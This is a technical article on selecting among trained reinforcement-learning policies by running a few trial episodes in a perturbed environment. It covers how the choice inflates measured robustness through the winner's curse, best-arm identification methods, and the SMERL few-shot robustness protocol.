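# Choosing among trained policies after a few trial runs, and what the choice does to measured robustness

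## Choosing a trained policy by trying several in the new environment

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called an agent acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more of them. Training produces a policy, a rule that maps what the agent observes to what it does. One training method can produce many policies for the same task, and policies with similar scores in the training environment can score very differently when the environment changes. Some researchers who test robustness therefore run several policies a few times in the changed environment, keep the best, and report its score.

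A simulated two-legged runner will serve as an example. At every instant its policy reads the joint angles and speeds and sets the motors, and faster forward movement earns more reward. One run, from the start until the runner falls or time runs out, is an episode. The total reward from that run is its return. A second run usually gives a slightly different return, because the starting posture varies and many policies act partly at random. The quantity of interest is therefore the policy value, which is an expectation:

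$$V(\pi, E) = \mathbb{E}\,[R(\tau)]$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode that policy $\pi$ produces in environment $E$, and $R(\tau)$ is its return. Echevarrieta, Arza and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Tracking in Reinforcement Learning*, use this definition (with an optional discount on later rewards) and note that the value can be calculated exactly only when the environment's dynamics are known and the problem is small. Otherwise, researchers estimate it by averaging returns over a finite number of episodes. A policy's value is defined only for a particular environment $E$, which includes the ground and the motors.

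Suppose five runners were trained on flat ground with the same code but different training seeds. The training seed is the random number that fixes one training run, including the starting weights of the neural network. A researcher now puts a low obstacle on the track. A controlled change like this is called a perturbation; other examples are a push or a failed motor. Learning has stopped, so the runners' policies stay fixed. The five are equally fast on flat ground but may not be with the obstacle in place.

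### Why equal scores come apart

Training on flat ground rewards speed, and more than one gait is fast. One runner may keep its feet just above the floor while another lifts its knees high. If both earn the same return, training favours neither gait, and the random seed determines which one the policy learns. When the obstacle is added, the runner with the low feet trips. This is called underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documented it in many practical machine-learning systems, where models that differed only in their random seed behaved differently under stress tests. The effect can be large for walking too. *One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists five policies for a simulated walker that score between 794 and 894 on clear ground and between 452 and 766 with an obstacle of height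 0.3.

A wider spread of scores makes choosing worthwhile only if the order of the policies changes as well. Early evidence on that comes from Raileanu, Goldstein and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Adaptation to New Environments via Policy-Dynamics Value Functions*. They trained policies in each of twenty variants of a task and ran every policy in all twenty variants. In their Spaceship task, a charged ship must cross a room to a door while two fixed charges pull or push it off course. The reward shrinks with the ship's final distance from the door, so a score near 1 is very good. The variants (E1 to E20) differ in the strength and sign of the fixed charges, and policy P7 trained in E7, P17 in E17, and so on. Five of the twenty policies, in three of the variants, show the pattern:

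| Policy | E1 | E5 | E15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P2 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| P7 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.64 |
| P9 | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| P14 | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| P17 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.94 |

P7 and P17 are nearly level in E1, but P7 leads by 0.20 in E5 and trails by 0.30 in E15. This reversal is unsurprising because only one of the fixed charges is active in both E5 and E15, and its sign flips between them. Steering that corrects for a pull presumably worsens performance under a push.

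The reversals are larger in a task where a four-legged walker faces wind from varying directions. Policy P5 has the highest return of all twenty policies in E1, at 935, but scores −236 in E12. The best policy in E12 is P12, with a return of 235, and it ranks second from last in E1.

The Swimmer task, in which a three-link robot swims in a current, gives the opposite result. Returns vary widely with the direction of the current (P8's drops from 214 in E1 to 25 in E11), but the policies' ranking barely changes. P8 comes first in eighteen of the twenty variants and second or third in the other two. A perturbation can therefore greatly lower every policy's return without making a new choice worthwhile. On this task, trials in the new environment would gain almost nothing over always using P8.

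Each policy in these tables trained in a different variant, so comparisons make sense only within a column, and the spread reflects the training conditions as well as the seed. Two robotics papers report cases closer to the five runners. In *Dexterous Robotic Manipulation using Deep Reinforcement Learning and Knowledge Transfer* (2022), the seed that did best in the simulator did relatively poorly on the real robot. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues, 2026), some seeds learned to turn a peg the right way round by dropping it above the hole and catching it again. This works in simulation, but it needs precise timing and tends to fail on hardware.

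Policies with higher training scores may even perform worse in the new environment. Khor and Weng (2025), in *Post-Convergence Sim-to-Real Policy Transfer*, tested thirteen policies for a humanoid robot, all taken after training reward had levelled off, by having the real robot step in place with each. The rank correlation between training reward and real performance was negative. Thirteen policies and one simple movement are not much to generalise from, but the result shows why people want to try the candidates out.

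### The protocol and its budget

The procedure has four steps:

1. Train a candidate set of $K$ policies.
2. Run trial episodes, in which the candidates act in the new environment.
3. Choose one candidate, usually the one with the highest average return in its trials.
4. Score that candidate on evaluation episodes, which are fresh runs in the same environment that had no part in the choice.

The candidates can be snapshots from a single training run instead of policies trained from different seeds, since performance often rises and falls during training. Echevarrieta and colleagues found that the two usual practices, keeping the last snapshot or the best of those tested periodically, can yield a policy considerably worse than the best one in the run.

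Trials can also be run in stages. *NFQ2.0* (2025), a study of a physical cart that balances a pole, found that one test run per policy could do little more than separate stable policies from unstable ones. It recommends using short tests to draw up a shortlist, then running the shortlisted policies for longer.

Step 4 guards against the winner's curse, the tendency of the highest of several noisy scores to overstate the winner's true value. An experimenter who skips this step and quotes the winning trial score will usually report too high a number.

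It is hard to know how often researchers carry out steps 1 to 3 without reporting them. Khor and Weng write that people commonly pick a policy for a real robot by going back and forth between simulator and robot, and say they know of no publication that explicitly addresses this step.

The trial budget, meaning the number of trial episodes allowed, causes confusion because it can be counted in three ways. With $K = 5$ candidates and two trial episodes for each, the budget is two if counted per policy, ten if counted in total, and five if counted in policies tried. For the same five candidates, "a budget of five" could mean one episode each, five episodes each, or an unstated number of episodes each. Kumar and colleagues, who call their version of the protocol "few-shot robustness", count total episodes.

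A per-policy count doesn't show how the total number of episodes grows with the number of candidates. At two episodes each, going from five candidates to fifty raises the total from ten to one hundred, while the per-policy budget stays at two. The increase hardly matters in a simulator, but on a physical robot every episode takes time, and a bad policy can break something. None of the three counts includes evaluation episodes, though a robot laboratory has to run those too.

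Some methods choose a policy using less than one episode. Raileanu and colleagues propose a method that infers the kind of environment from the first one to four time steps of a run, then selects a policy for the rest of that run.

### Four numbers called robustness

Let $v_1, \dots, v_K$ be the candidates' values in the new environment, and let $p_i$ be the probability that the trials lead to the choice of candidate $i$. Papers use the word robustness for at least four functions of these values. The five Spaceship policies can illustrate them, with E1 as the familiar environment, E15 as the new one, and the averages in the table used in place of exact values. The example uses invented choice probabilities of 0.6 for P17, 0.3 for P14 and 0.1 for P9.

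| Quantity | Formula | Result in E15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Value of one policy fixed in advance | $v_j$ | 0.79 (P2, joint best in E1) |
| Average over the set | $\frac{1}{K}\sum_i v_i$ | 0.81 |
| Value of the policy chosen after trials | $\sum_i p_i v_i$ | 0.90 |
| Value of the best in the set | $\max_i v_i$ | 0.94 |

The same five policies in the same environment have a robustness of 0.79 or 0.94, depending on the definition. If one research group reports the value of a single fixed policy and another reports the value after trials, the second group's method will look better by 0.11 here, even if both groups have identical policies.

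Some relations between the four values hold in general. The expected value of a policy chosen at random from the set is the average. The value after selecting a single candidate cannot exceed the maximum, and the difference between the two is the selection regret, 0.04 in this example. More trials normally reduce this regret. A policy fixed in advance can have any value from the lowest in the set to the highest.

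The performance of the best policy in the set is convenient for theory, and Kumar and colleagues build their formal training objective on it. Obtaining it in practice requires knowing which policy is best, which the trials are meant to determine.

A score obtained after selection therefore describes a set of policies together with a way of choosing among them. It depends on $K$, the number of trials and the rule for picking a winner, and it can rise even when none of the policies has changed. This is easiest to miss when a researcher plots measured robustness over many perturbations and chooses a policy afresh at each point. Each of the five Spaceship policies scores 0.80 or lower in at least one of the variants E1, E5 and E15, yet perfect choices among them would give 0.97, 0.97 and 0.94, which could be mistaken for the scores of a single steady policy.

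The score after selection is the right measure if the person who deploys the robot can run trials on site, but not if the robot has to work the first time. In both cases, readers need to know how much of the score came from training and how much from selecting the policy.

### Zero-shot and few-shot testing

Zero-shot testing avoids the problem by allowing no trials. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines it as forbidding both further training in the test environments and any data from them. The trial protocol does not meet this definition, even though no policy learns during the trials, because the returns from trial episodes are data from the test environment.

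*Auriga Technical Report* (2026), which describes a system that lets a general-purpose AI model operate robot arms, explicitly rules out any trial on the target task that could be used to develop or select prompts, programs, skills or policies, including trials on other layouts of the same task. Each test case gets one run, and failures count. The robot may still recover from a dropped object within that run, so zero-shot testing allows some adaptation.

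*LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for individual robot policies without selecting among them. It tested fourteen existing policies on 8,000 pairs of simulated runs each. Both runs in a pair begin with identical actions, and then something changes partway through one of them, such as the position of the target or the camera. The change lowered every policy's success rate, by between 11.0 and 25.7 percentage points. Each figure is for a single policy that had no chance to try the changed scene first.

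"Few-shot" is a looser term, because it covers both practice and selection. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) shows an agent improving with practice, by comparing its score on its first trial of an unfamiliar task with its score after several trials at it. The trial protocol is a form of selection, because the experimenter learns which policy to use but the policies themselves don't improve.

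A policy can also be selected without any trials in the new environment. Yin and colleagues trained several seeds, added noise to each policy's actions in simulation, and sent the policy with the highest success rate to the real robot. Because the choice used no real-world data, the result counts as zero-shot under the survey's definition, and the selected policy was fixed in advance. They also report that the noise test correlates well with real-world performance, which they could have learned only by running more than one of the policies on the robot.

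## What noisy trials do to the choice and to the winner's score

Noise in the trial returns can lead to choosing the wrong policy and to the winner's curse, in which the chosen policy's score tends to overstate its true performance. A simple statistical model shows how large both errors are and how fast they shrink with more trials.

### A normal model of selection

Suppose a training method produces policies whose values in the new environment follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean $m$ and standard deviation $t$, so $t$ measures how much the policies really differ. A single episode returns the policy's value plus normal noise with mean zero and standard deviation $s$, which measures how much one policy's return varies from run to run. Each of the $K$ policies gets $n$ trials, and the experimenter keeps the one with the highest average. *AlphaRank* (Zhou, Hong and Peng, 2024)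 also assumes normal values and normal noise when picking the best of several simulated alternatives, and describes this as one of the most common assumptions in Bayesian statistics.

Averaging $n$ episodes reduces the noise to $s/\sqrt{n}$. Value and noise are independent, so their variances add, and the trial averages scatter around $m$ with standard deviation

$$w = \sqrt{t^2 + s^2/n}.$$

The highest of $K$ independent normal draws is, on average, $c$ standard deviations above their mean, where $c$ depends only on $K$. Its value is 0.564 for two policies, 1.163 for five, 1.539 for ten and 2.508 for a hundred. The winner's expected trial score is therefore $m + cw$.

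The winner's expected value is lower, because luck contributed to its lead. Of the variance in the trial averages, only the share $t^2/w^2$ comes from real differences between policies. Under the normal model, a policy whose average lies $d$ above $m$ has an expected value of $m + (t^2/w^2)\,d$, and the other policies' averages add no information about it. Substituting the winner's expected lead, $d = cw$, gives

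$$\text{expected value of the winner} = m + \frac{c\,t^2}{w}, \qquad \text{expected trial score of the winner} = m + c\,w.$$

The winner's measured score exceeds its true value by $c\,(s^2/n)/w$ on average, a gap called the winner's curse. The best of the $K$ policies has an expected value of $m + ct$, so the expected selection regret is $ct\,(1 - t/w)$.

### Five policies with equal spread and noise

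Let $K = 5$ and $t = s = 100$, so luck in a single episode matters as much as the choice of policy. The table gives gains over $m$, the expected value of a policy picked at random.

| Trials per policy | Total episodes | Apparent gain | True gain | Overstatement | Regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5 | 164 | 82 | 82 | 34 |
| 2 | 10 | 142 | 95 | 47 | 21 |
| 5 | 25 | 127 | 106 | 21 | 10 |
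| 10 | 50 | 122 | 111 | 11 | 5 |
| Perfect knowledge | – | 116 | 116 | 0 | 0 |

One trial of each policy is enough to make a good choice. Choosing this way gains 82 of the 116 points that perfect knowledge would give, and another 45 episodes add only 29. But the winner's score in that trial is a poor measure of the winner, because half of the apparent gain is luck.

As the number of trials per policy increases, the winner's apparent gain falls and its true gain rises. A laboratory that ran one trial per policy would report a gain of 164 for a policy that is really 82 above average. A laboratory that ran ten would report a gain of 122 for a better policy, so anyone who compared the two reported gains would prefer the worse policy.

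In the extreme case, the policies are identical ($t = 0$), yet with $s = 100$ and one trial each, the winner still appears to be 116 points better than average. Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, make the same point about machine-learning models picked for their measured performance, where the upward bias is greatest when many close competitors could have won.

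With one trial per policy, an experimenter can't tell how much of the spread in scores comes from real differences between policies and how much comes from noise. Five policies with $t = s = 100$ produce trial scores with a standard deviation of 141, and so do five identical policies with $s = 141$. The apparent gain is 164 in both cases, but the true gain is 82 in the first and zero in the second. To tell the two cases apart, the experimenter has to run at least some policies more than once.

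### Scoring the winner on fresh episodes

The overstatement doesn't depend on the normal curve. *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) derives it from Jensen's inequality for randomised experiments in which a firm adopts the best-performing treatment. The expected maximum of several unbiased estimates is at least as large as the maximum of the true values. The winning trial score is therefore too high on average even as an estimate of the best candidate's true score, and the chosen policy may be worse than that candidate.

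Berman and colleagues measure the winning score's bias against both the winner's own value and the best candidate's value, and show that the two biases differ by exactly the regret. With five policies and one trial each, the score exceeds these values by 82 and 48, and the difference, 34, is the regret in the table.

Evaluating the chosen policy on fresh episodes removes the bias. The noise in these episodes is independent of the noise that affected the choice, so their average is an unbiased estimate of the policy's expected return, whatever the distribution of returns. The average still has sampling error. With $s = 100$, ten evaluation episodes give a standard error of 32.

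That average has to exclude the trial episodes. Pooling the winner's single trial with ten evaluation episodes would leave a bias of 82/11, or about 7 points. If an experimenter dislikes the evaluation score and goes back to try another candidate, the evaluation becomes another round of trials.

When the total number of episodes is fixed, using some to evaluate the winner leaves fewer for choosing it. Suppose a robot laboratory can run ten episodes for five policies, again with $t = s = 100$. If it gives each policy two trials, the true gain is 95, but the winner's only score is 47 too high. If it gives each policy one trial and runs the winner five more times, the true gain drops to 82, but the laboratory gets an unbiased score with a standard error of 45. Zrnic and Fithian describe the same trade-off for methods that split the data, and they offer a corrected confidence interval as an alternative.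 In simulations with two treatments, Berman and colleagues found that using all the data to pick the winner kept regret lowest.

Testing the winner on fresh episodes corrects its score, but the corrected score still includes the benefit of selection. When five policies are tried once each, the selected policy scores on average 82 points more than a single policy fixed in advance, even if the training method is the same. The selected policy will keep earning those points, but they come from the extra candidates and the trials.

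In the model, selection also helps more when a method produces more varied policies. With one trial for each of five policies and $s = 100$, doubling $t$ from 100 to 200 raises the true gain from 82 to 208. A method with a lower average and a wider spread can therefore do worse than another method when the policy is fixed in advance, but better when the policy is chosen after trials.

### More policies or more trials of each

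Ten trial episodes can cover ten policies once, five policies twice or two policies five times. A larger $K$ raises $c$, while a larger $n$ reduces the noise. With $t = 100$, the model gives these gains:

| Plan | True gain, $s = 100$ | Apparent gain, $s = 100$ | True gain, $s = 300$ | Apparent gain, $s = 300$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 policies, 1 trial each | 109 | 218 | 49 | 487 |
| 5 policies, 2 trials each | 95 | 142 | 50 | 273 |
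| 2 policies, 5 trials each | 52 | 62 | 34 | 94 |

At moderate noise, the widest search does best. When the noise is three times the spread between policies, trying ten policies once each and trying five twice each work about equally well. The five-policy plan does better once $s$ exceeds roughly 2.5 times $t$, but by at most 7 per cent at any noise level. Narrowing the search to two policies is worse in both columns.

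The apparent gains differ much more. At $s = 300$ the two leading plans choose equally good policies, but the winning trial score is 214 points higher for the ten-policy plan. Testing more candidates can therefore make robustness appear to improve greatly when the true gain is unchanged.

The table leaves out the computing needed for training, which is twice as much for ten policies from different seeds as for five. This may matter more than the trials if the trials run in a simulator. The table is also based on the assumption that each added policy comes from the same distribution as the rest.

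### Where the model fails

When a legged robot falls, the episode can end with almost no reward, so returns cluster at two levels instead of following a bell curve. Suppose that a fast runner earns 1,000 when it stays up but falls at the start of one episode in five and earns nothing, for an average return of 800. A steadier runner always earns 850. With one trial each, the fast runner wins the comparison 80 per cent of the time, so the chosen policy has an expected return of 810, which is lower than the 825 expected from choosing at random.

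Adding trials doesn't steadily improve the choice either. With six trials each, the fast runner comes out ahead only if it never falls, which happens 26 per cent of the time. With seven, it can fall once and still average 857, so it comes out ahead 58 per cent of the time. With ten, it does so 38 per cent of the time. In the normal model, by contrast, selection always beats a random pick when the policies differ, and each extra round of trials improves the choice.

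Policies may also share strengths and weaknesses, as snapshots from one training run tend to. If the values of any two candidates have correlation $r$, the shared part shifts all of them together and doesn't help tell them apart, so the effective spread is $t\sqrt{1-r}$. With $r = 0.75$, five policies and one trial each, the true gain falls from 82 to 26, while the apparent gain only falls from 164 to 130. Correlated noise, however, makes the comparison more accurate. If every candidate starts from the same set of postures, the luck of the starting posture affects them all similarly and partly cancels out.

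The model also gives every policy the same noise. In practice, a reckless policy may have far more variable returns than a cautious one, and among several candidates of equal value, the most variable is the most likely to get the top score. Unequal numbers of trials have the same effect. Zhou and colleagues cite the known result that when noise is large and the candidates are close, extra trials of the best candidate can lower the chance of choosing it. For example, if the best of ten nearly equal policies has had one trial and the others a hundred each, the others' averages are close together, and the best policy's noisy average lands above all of them about 44 per cent of the time. After a hundred trials of its own, it comes first only slightly more often than one time in ten.

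### Ways to spend the trial budget

Statisticians and computer scientists study this choice as best-arm identification. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit, an imaginary row of slot machines with unknown average payouts. Each candidate policy is an arm, and each trial episode is one pull. In the fixed-budget version, the experimenter has $B$ episodes and must name a winner after using them.

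We have assumed so far that trials are split equally, so each policy gets $B/K$ of them. This is simple but wastes episodes on policies that are obviously bad.

Sequential halving, introduced by Karnin, Koren and Somekh in *Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2013), gives fewer trials to policies that do badly early on. It divides the budget equally among $\log_2 K$ rounds, rounded up, where $K$ is the number of policies. Each round gives every surviving policy the same number of trials and then drops the worse half. With eight policies and 24 episodes, there are three rounds of eight episodes. All eight policies get one trial, the best four get two more, and the best two get another four. The two finalists therefore get seven trials each, compared with three if all policies shared the episodes equally. In the standard version, each round's ranking uses only that round's episodes,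 which simplifies the mathematics but ignores earlier results that an experimenter might prefer to use. *Fixed-Budget Best-Arm Identification with Heterogeneous Reward Variances* (2023) extends the method to candidates with different amounts of noise.

An upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule decides after every episode which policy to run next. It gives each policy an index, such as

$$\bar{x}_i + a\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n_i}},$$

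where $\bar{x}_i$ is the policy's average return so far, $n_i$ is its number of trials, and $a$ sets how strongly the rule favours policies with few trials. The policy with the highest index runs next. Say that $a = 1$ and $s = 100$, and the two leading policies scored 210 and 180 in their first trials. Their indices are 310 and 280, so the first policy runs again. If it now returns 100, its average drops to 155 and its index to 226, and the next episode goes to the second policy.

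UCB rules that aim to collect as much reward as possible during the trials soon stop testing the runners-up, which is inefficient when only the final choice counts. According to *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025), Audibert and colleagues proposed a UCB rule for choosing the best arm and proved it optimal up to logarithmic factors. However, its constant $a$ is difficult to set because the experimenter must know how hard the problem is, which depends on the unknown gaps between the policies.

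Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, used a UCB rule to share a limited budget among $K$ trained policies in simulated robot tasks. They report better results than from dividing the budget equally or committing to a single policy. The improvement can't be credited to better selection alone, because the policies also keep learning during the trials and the UCB index uses a forecast of each policy's future performance.

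Another approach is to train a neural network to allocate the trials. Zhou and colleagues train one on simulated selection problems. Russo, Welch and Pacchiano (2025), in *In-Context Learning for Pure Exploration*, train a transformer (the type of network behind most language models) that picks the next trial and names the winner. They found it competitive with hand-designed adaptive rules. Both methods need a distribution of practice problems, which here would require a prior guess at how much the policies and their returns vary.

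*On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) shows that under sequential halving, an adaptive rule, every candidate's average return is too low in expectation. A policy that does badly early by chance gets no more trials, so its low average stands, while a policy that does well early by chance gets more trials, which dilute the effect of that luck. A researcher who used these averages to estimate how good a typical candidate is would get too low an estimate and overstate the benefit of selection. When every candidate gets the same number of trials, the average over all candidates does not have this bias.

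With five policies and five episodes, these allocation methods are irrelevant. A UCB rule has to run every policy once before it can compare averages, which uses the whole budget. Sequential halving divides its episodes equally among three rounds and needs at least five in the first, so it requires at least 15 in total.

### What the error bounds guarantee

Theorists usually judge these methods by an upper bound on the probability of choosing any policy other than the best. Number the policies from best to worst, and let $\Delta_i$ be the amount by which the $i$-th policy's value falls short of the best. For sequential halving with normal noise, a standard form of the bound is

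$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le 3\log_2 K \cdot \exp\!\left(-\frac{B}{16\,H_2\log_2 K}\right), \qquad H_2 = \max_{i\ge 2}\frac{i\,s^2}{\Delta_i^2}.$$

$H_2$ measures difficulty, and is large when the noise is large or when many policies are close to the best. Because of the exponential term, the bound eventually falls very fast as the budget grows.

At five episodes the bound is too loose to be informative. Suppose $K = 5$ and $s = 100$, and all four rivals trail the best policy by 100. Then $H_2 = 5$, the factor in front is $3 \times 2.32 = 6.97$, and the exponential is 0.97. The bound is therefore 6.8, but a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. It takes 361 episodes to bring the bound below 1 and about 920 to bring it down to 5 per cent.

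The trials themselves are much more informative than that. In the same example, one trial each picks the best policy 49 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for a random pick. The corresponding bound for equal shares is

$$P(\text{wrong choice}) \le \sum_{i=2}^{K}\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\,\Delta_i^2}{4s^2}\right),$$

which gives 3.1 for one trial each and first drops below 1 at six trials each, or 30 episodes. Equal shares have the better guarantee here because all the rivals are equally far behind, so there are no hopeless candidates to drop early. Sequential halving has the advantage when one rival is close and many others are far behind.

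Cleverer rules can improve on this only so far. Carpentier and Locatelli, in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem* (2016), proved that for any rule there are problems on which the error probability is at least of the order of

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{B}{H\log K}\right), \qquad H = \sum_{i\ge 2}\frac{s^2}{\Delta_i^2},$$

up to constants in the exponent. The $\log K$ is the price of not knowing in advance how difficult the problem is. Sequential halving comes close to this limit, but the result concerns large budgets and doesn't rank the methods at five or ten episodes.

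For robot policies, selection regret is also often a better target than the probability of a wrong choice. Picking a policy that is one point below the best counts as an error, even though almost no performance is lost, whereas selection regret weights each mistake by the performance it loses. Zhao, Stephens and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Simple Regret*, proved that the expected regret of sequential halving is at most of the order of $s\sqrt{K/B}$, up to logarithmic factors, whatever the policies' true values are. Quadrupling the budget therefore halves this worst-case bound.

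### Fewer episodes than policies

A laboratory with a hundred trained policies and ten episodes can't try them all. If it doesn't know which policies are alike, it can only try a random subset. In the normal model with $t = s = 100$, trying ten random policies once each and picking the highest scorer gives a true gain of 109, the same as if the laboratory had trained only those ten. If it knew the true performance of all hundred, the gain would be 251. The subset has only a 10 per cent chance of containing the best policy, but a 67 per cent chance of containing at least one of the top ten.

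Finding a good policy is thus a realistic aim even when finding the best one is not, but a selection rule can start returning good policies long before the data could prove that they are good. Katz-Samuels and Jamieson, in *The True Sample Complexity of Identifying Good Arms* (2019), illustrate the difference between finding and proving with a list of $K$ numbers, a run of ones followed by a run of zeros. Someone who guesses that the list has this form can find the switch by binary search in about $\log_2 K$ looks. To verify the answer without assuming the form, they would have to look at all $K$ numbers.

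A large subset probably contains a good policy but leaves few trials for finding it, while a small one may contain no good policy. The best size depends on how many good policies there are, which the experimenter doesn't know. Zhao and colleagues' bracketing sequential halving removes the need to guess. It starts with a small random subset and adds larger ones as the budget grows. It divides the episodes equally among the subsets opened so far and runs a form of sequential halving inside each, then chooses the subset winner with the highest average at that point. If $m$ of the $K$ candidates are good and the rest are worse by a fixed gap, the number of episodes needed grows with $K/m$ instead of $K$.

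The method was tested on ratings from the *New Yorker* cartoon caption contest, where each caption is a candidate and its value is the share of readers who found it at least somewhat funny. One contest had 5,969 captions. After 4,000 simulated ratings, fewer than one per caption, the regret was about 0.11, compared with about 0.18 for an earlier bracketing method based on a UCB rule. But a robot laboratory might have only five or ten episodes, so a trial has to provide information about policies that did not run. This is possible if similar policies earn similar returns, as Gaussian-process search assumes.

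## Five policies, one trial each: the SMERL protocol of 2020

Kumar and colleagues introduced the term "few-shot robustness" together with Structured Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning (SMERL), a method for training a set of policies worth choosing among. The agent trains in a single environment and then runs in a new one with the same states and actions but different dynamics or rewards. Their experiment uses five policies and five trial episodes, so each policy gets one trial.

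SMERL's motivating example is a walk through a forest. Ordinary training is like memorising only the shortest path, which is useless once something blocks it. A walker who also remembers other, slightly longer paths can switch to one of them.

### Training a set instead of a policy

Formally, the aim is to find the set of policies $\Pi$ that solves

$$\max_{\Pi}\ \min_{E\in S}\ \max_{\pi\in\Pi}\ V(\pi,E),$$

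where $S$ contains the environments the agent might meet. Working outwards from the right, the agent uses the best policy it has in each environment, the set's score is its result in the least favourable environment, and training looks for the set with the highest such score. Say that the short path through the forest is worth 10, a detour is worth 9, a blocked path is worth 0, and at most one path is blocked. A set with only the short path scores 0. Adding the detour raises the score to 9, but adding another policy that walks the short path changes nothing.

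The agent can't visit the environments in $S$ during training, so SMERL works towards a substitute goal, which is to make the policies as different as possible while each stays nearly optimal in the training environment. One neural network plays all five policies. It takes an extra input $z$, a number from 1 to 5 that stays fixed for a whole episode, and each value of $z$ gives one policy. A second network, the discriminator, looks at a state the robot has visited and guesses which $z$ was in use. The agent earns a bonus for being recognisable:

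$$\tilde r = \log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z).$$

Here $q(z \mid s)$ is the probability that the discriminator gives to the true $z$ in state $s$, and $p(z)$ is 1/5. The bonus is zero when the discriminator gives all five values of $z$ equal probability and $\log 5 \approx 1.61$ when it gives the true $z$ probability 1, so a policy gets a larger bonus in states that the others rarely visit. The bonus comes from DIAYN (short for "Diversity Is All You Need"), an earlier method that does not use the task reward.

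SMERL adds the bonus to the task reward $r$ only in episodes whose return $R$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal return $R^*$:

$$r_{\text{SMERL}} = r + \alpha\,\mathbb{1}[R \ge R^* - \varepsilon]\,\tilde r.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In the robot tasks, $\alpha$ is 10 and $\varepsilon$ is 10 per cent of $R^*$. At that weight the bonus can reach 16 points per time step, while a good simulated walker earns about 4.5 from the task. If the bonus were unconditional, training would probably favour it over the task. With the threshold, a policy that neglects the task loses the bonus as well as the task reward.

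SMERL uses soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning algorithm that also rewards the agent for keeping its actions somewhat random. Kumar and colleagues estimate $R^*$ by first training an ordinary SAC agent and using its return. In a toy task where the agent crosses a square arena to the opposite corner, six SMERL policies took distinct routes, while nearly all of the six SAC policies went straight across.

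### Where the theory promises success

The theory covers new environments that meet two conditions. The policy that is optimal in the new environment must come within $\varepsilon$ of the best return in the training environment, and it must follow the same trajectories in both. An environment where a tree has fallen on the short path meets both, because the detour was nearly as good before the tree fell and doesn't touch the tree.

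By this definition, the best policy for any covered environment is near-optimal in training. An agent that had learned all the near-optimal policies would therefore have an optimal one for every covered environment, without having trained in any of them. Kumar and colleagues also prove the converse, that every near-optimal deterministic policy is the best one for some covered environment. Informally, one can construct such an environment by leaving everything the policy does unchanged and penalizing every other action.

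Learning all the near-optimal policies is difficult because there can be so many. The proof that maximising diversity solves the max-min-max objective requires at least as many values of $z$ as there are near-optimal policies. A task with 20 states, each with two equally good actions, has $2^{20}$ such policies, about a million, while the SMERL robot experiments use five values of $z$. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and actions, whereas the robot tasks are continuous. It gives a reason to expect diversity to help, but it guarantees nothing about the experiments.

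Among the perturbations in the experiments, an obstacle fits the conditions well, since a runner that clears it can move exactly as it did before. A push on a joint fits less well, because it alters the motion of any runner it hits, so the trajectories can match only approximately. Kumar and colleagues treat only small perturbations as covered. For the walker under a push, they found that the best policy for the perturbed environment loses more return in the training environment as the push gets stronger, and that SMERL's return falls as this loss grows. That agrees with the theory, although a stronger push would lower the return of almost any method.

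### The test and the three tasks

In each perturbed environment, each of the five policies runs for one episode. The policy with the highest return then runs five more times, and the reported score is the average of those five runs. That score is free of the winner's curse, but the choice of policy depends on one episode each. During tests the policies take their average action instead of sampling one, which removes one source of luck. Kumar and colleagues don't report how much a policy's return still varies between runs. Chalumeau, Boige and colleagues (2022), in *Neuroevolution is a Competitive Alternative to Reinforcement Learning for Skill Discovery*, reimplemented SMERL and gave each policy 100 trials instead of one.

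The three tasks run in the physics simulator MuJoCo. A two-legged "cheetah" has to reach a point 3 units away within 500 time steps, and at each step it loses reward equal to its distance from that point. A two-legged walker and a one-legged hopper have to move forward for up to 200 steps, with extra reward for speed up to 5 units. The perturbations are an obstacle up to 0.6 high, a force on one joint from step 10 to step 15, and a failure of some motors that lasts up to 100 steps. The force goes up to 1,900 for the cheetah and 190 for the other two robots.

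Kumar and colleagues test three perturbations on each of three tasks and plot return against perturbation size for all nine comparisons. Each curve is the mean over three training seeds. The shaded band extends half a standard deviation either side of the mean, which is less than one standard error for three seeds.

### Separating selection from diversity

Only three of the five methods in these plots have anything to choose from:

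| Method | Reward in training | Policies | Trials used to choose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAC (1 policy) | Task only | 1 | 0 |
| RARL | Task only, against an adversary | 1 | 0 |
| SAC (5 policies) | Task only | 5 | 5 |
| SAC+DIAYN | Task plus bonus, always | 5 | 5 |
| SMERL | Task plus bonus, near the optimum | 5 | 5 |

SMERL did as well as or better than both versions of SAC in all nine comparisons. It has both the diversity bonus and five trials, while SAC with one policy has neither. SAC with five policies has the trials but not the bonus, and it beat SAC with one policy in every comparison except the cheetah with an obstacle. The gap between the two versions of SAC therefore estimates what selection adds, and the gap between five-policy SAC and SMERL estimates what diversity adds. In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Kumar and colleagues reported only two tasks and no five-policy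 SAC, so readers could not separate the two effects.

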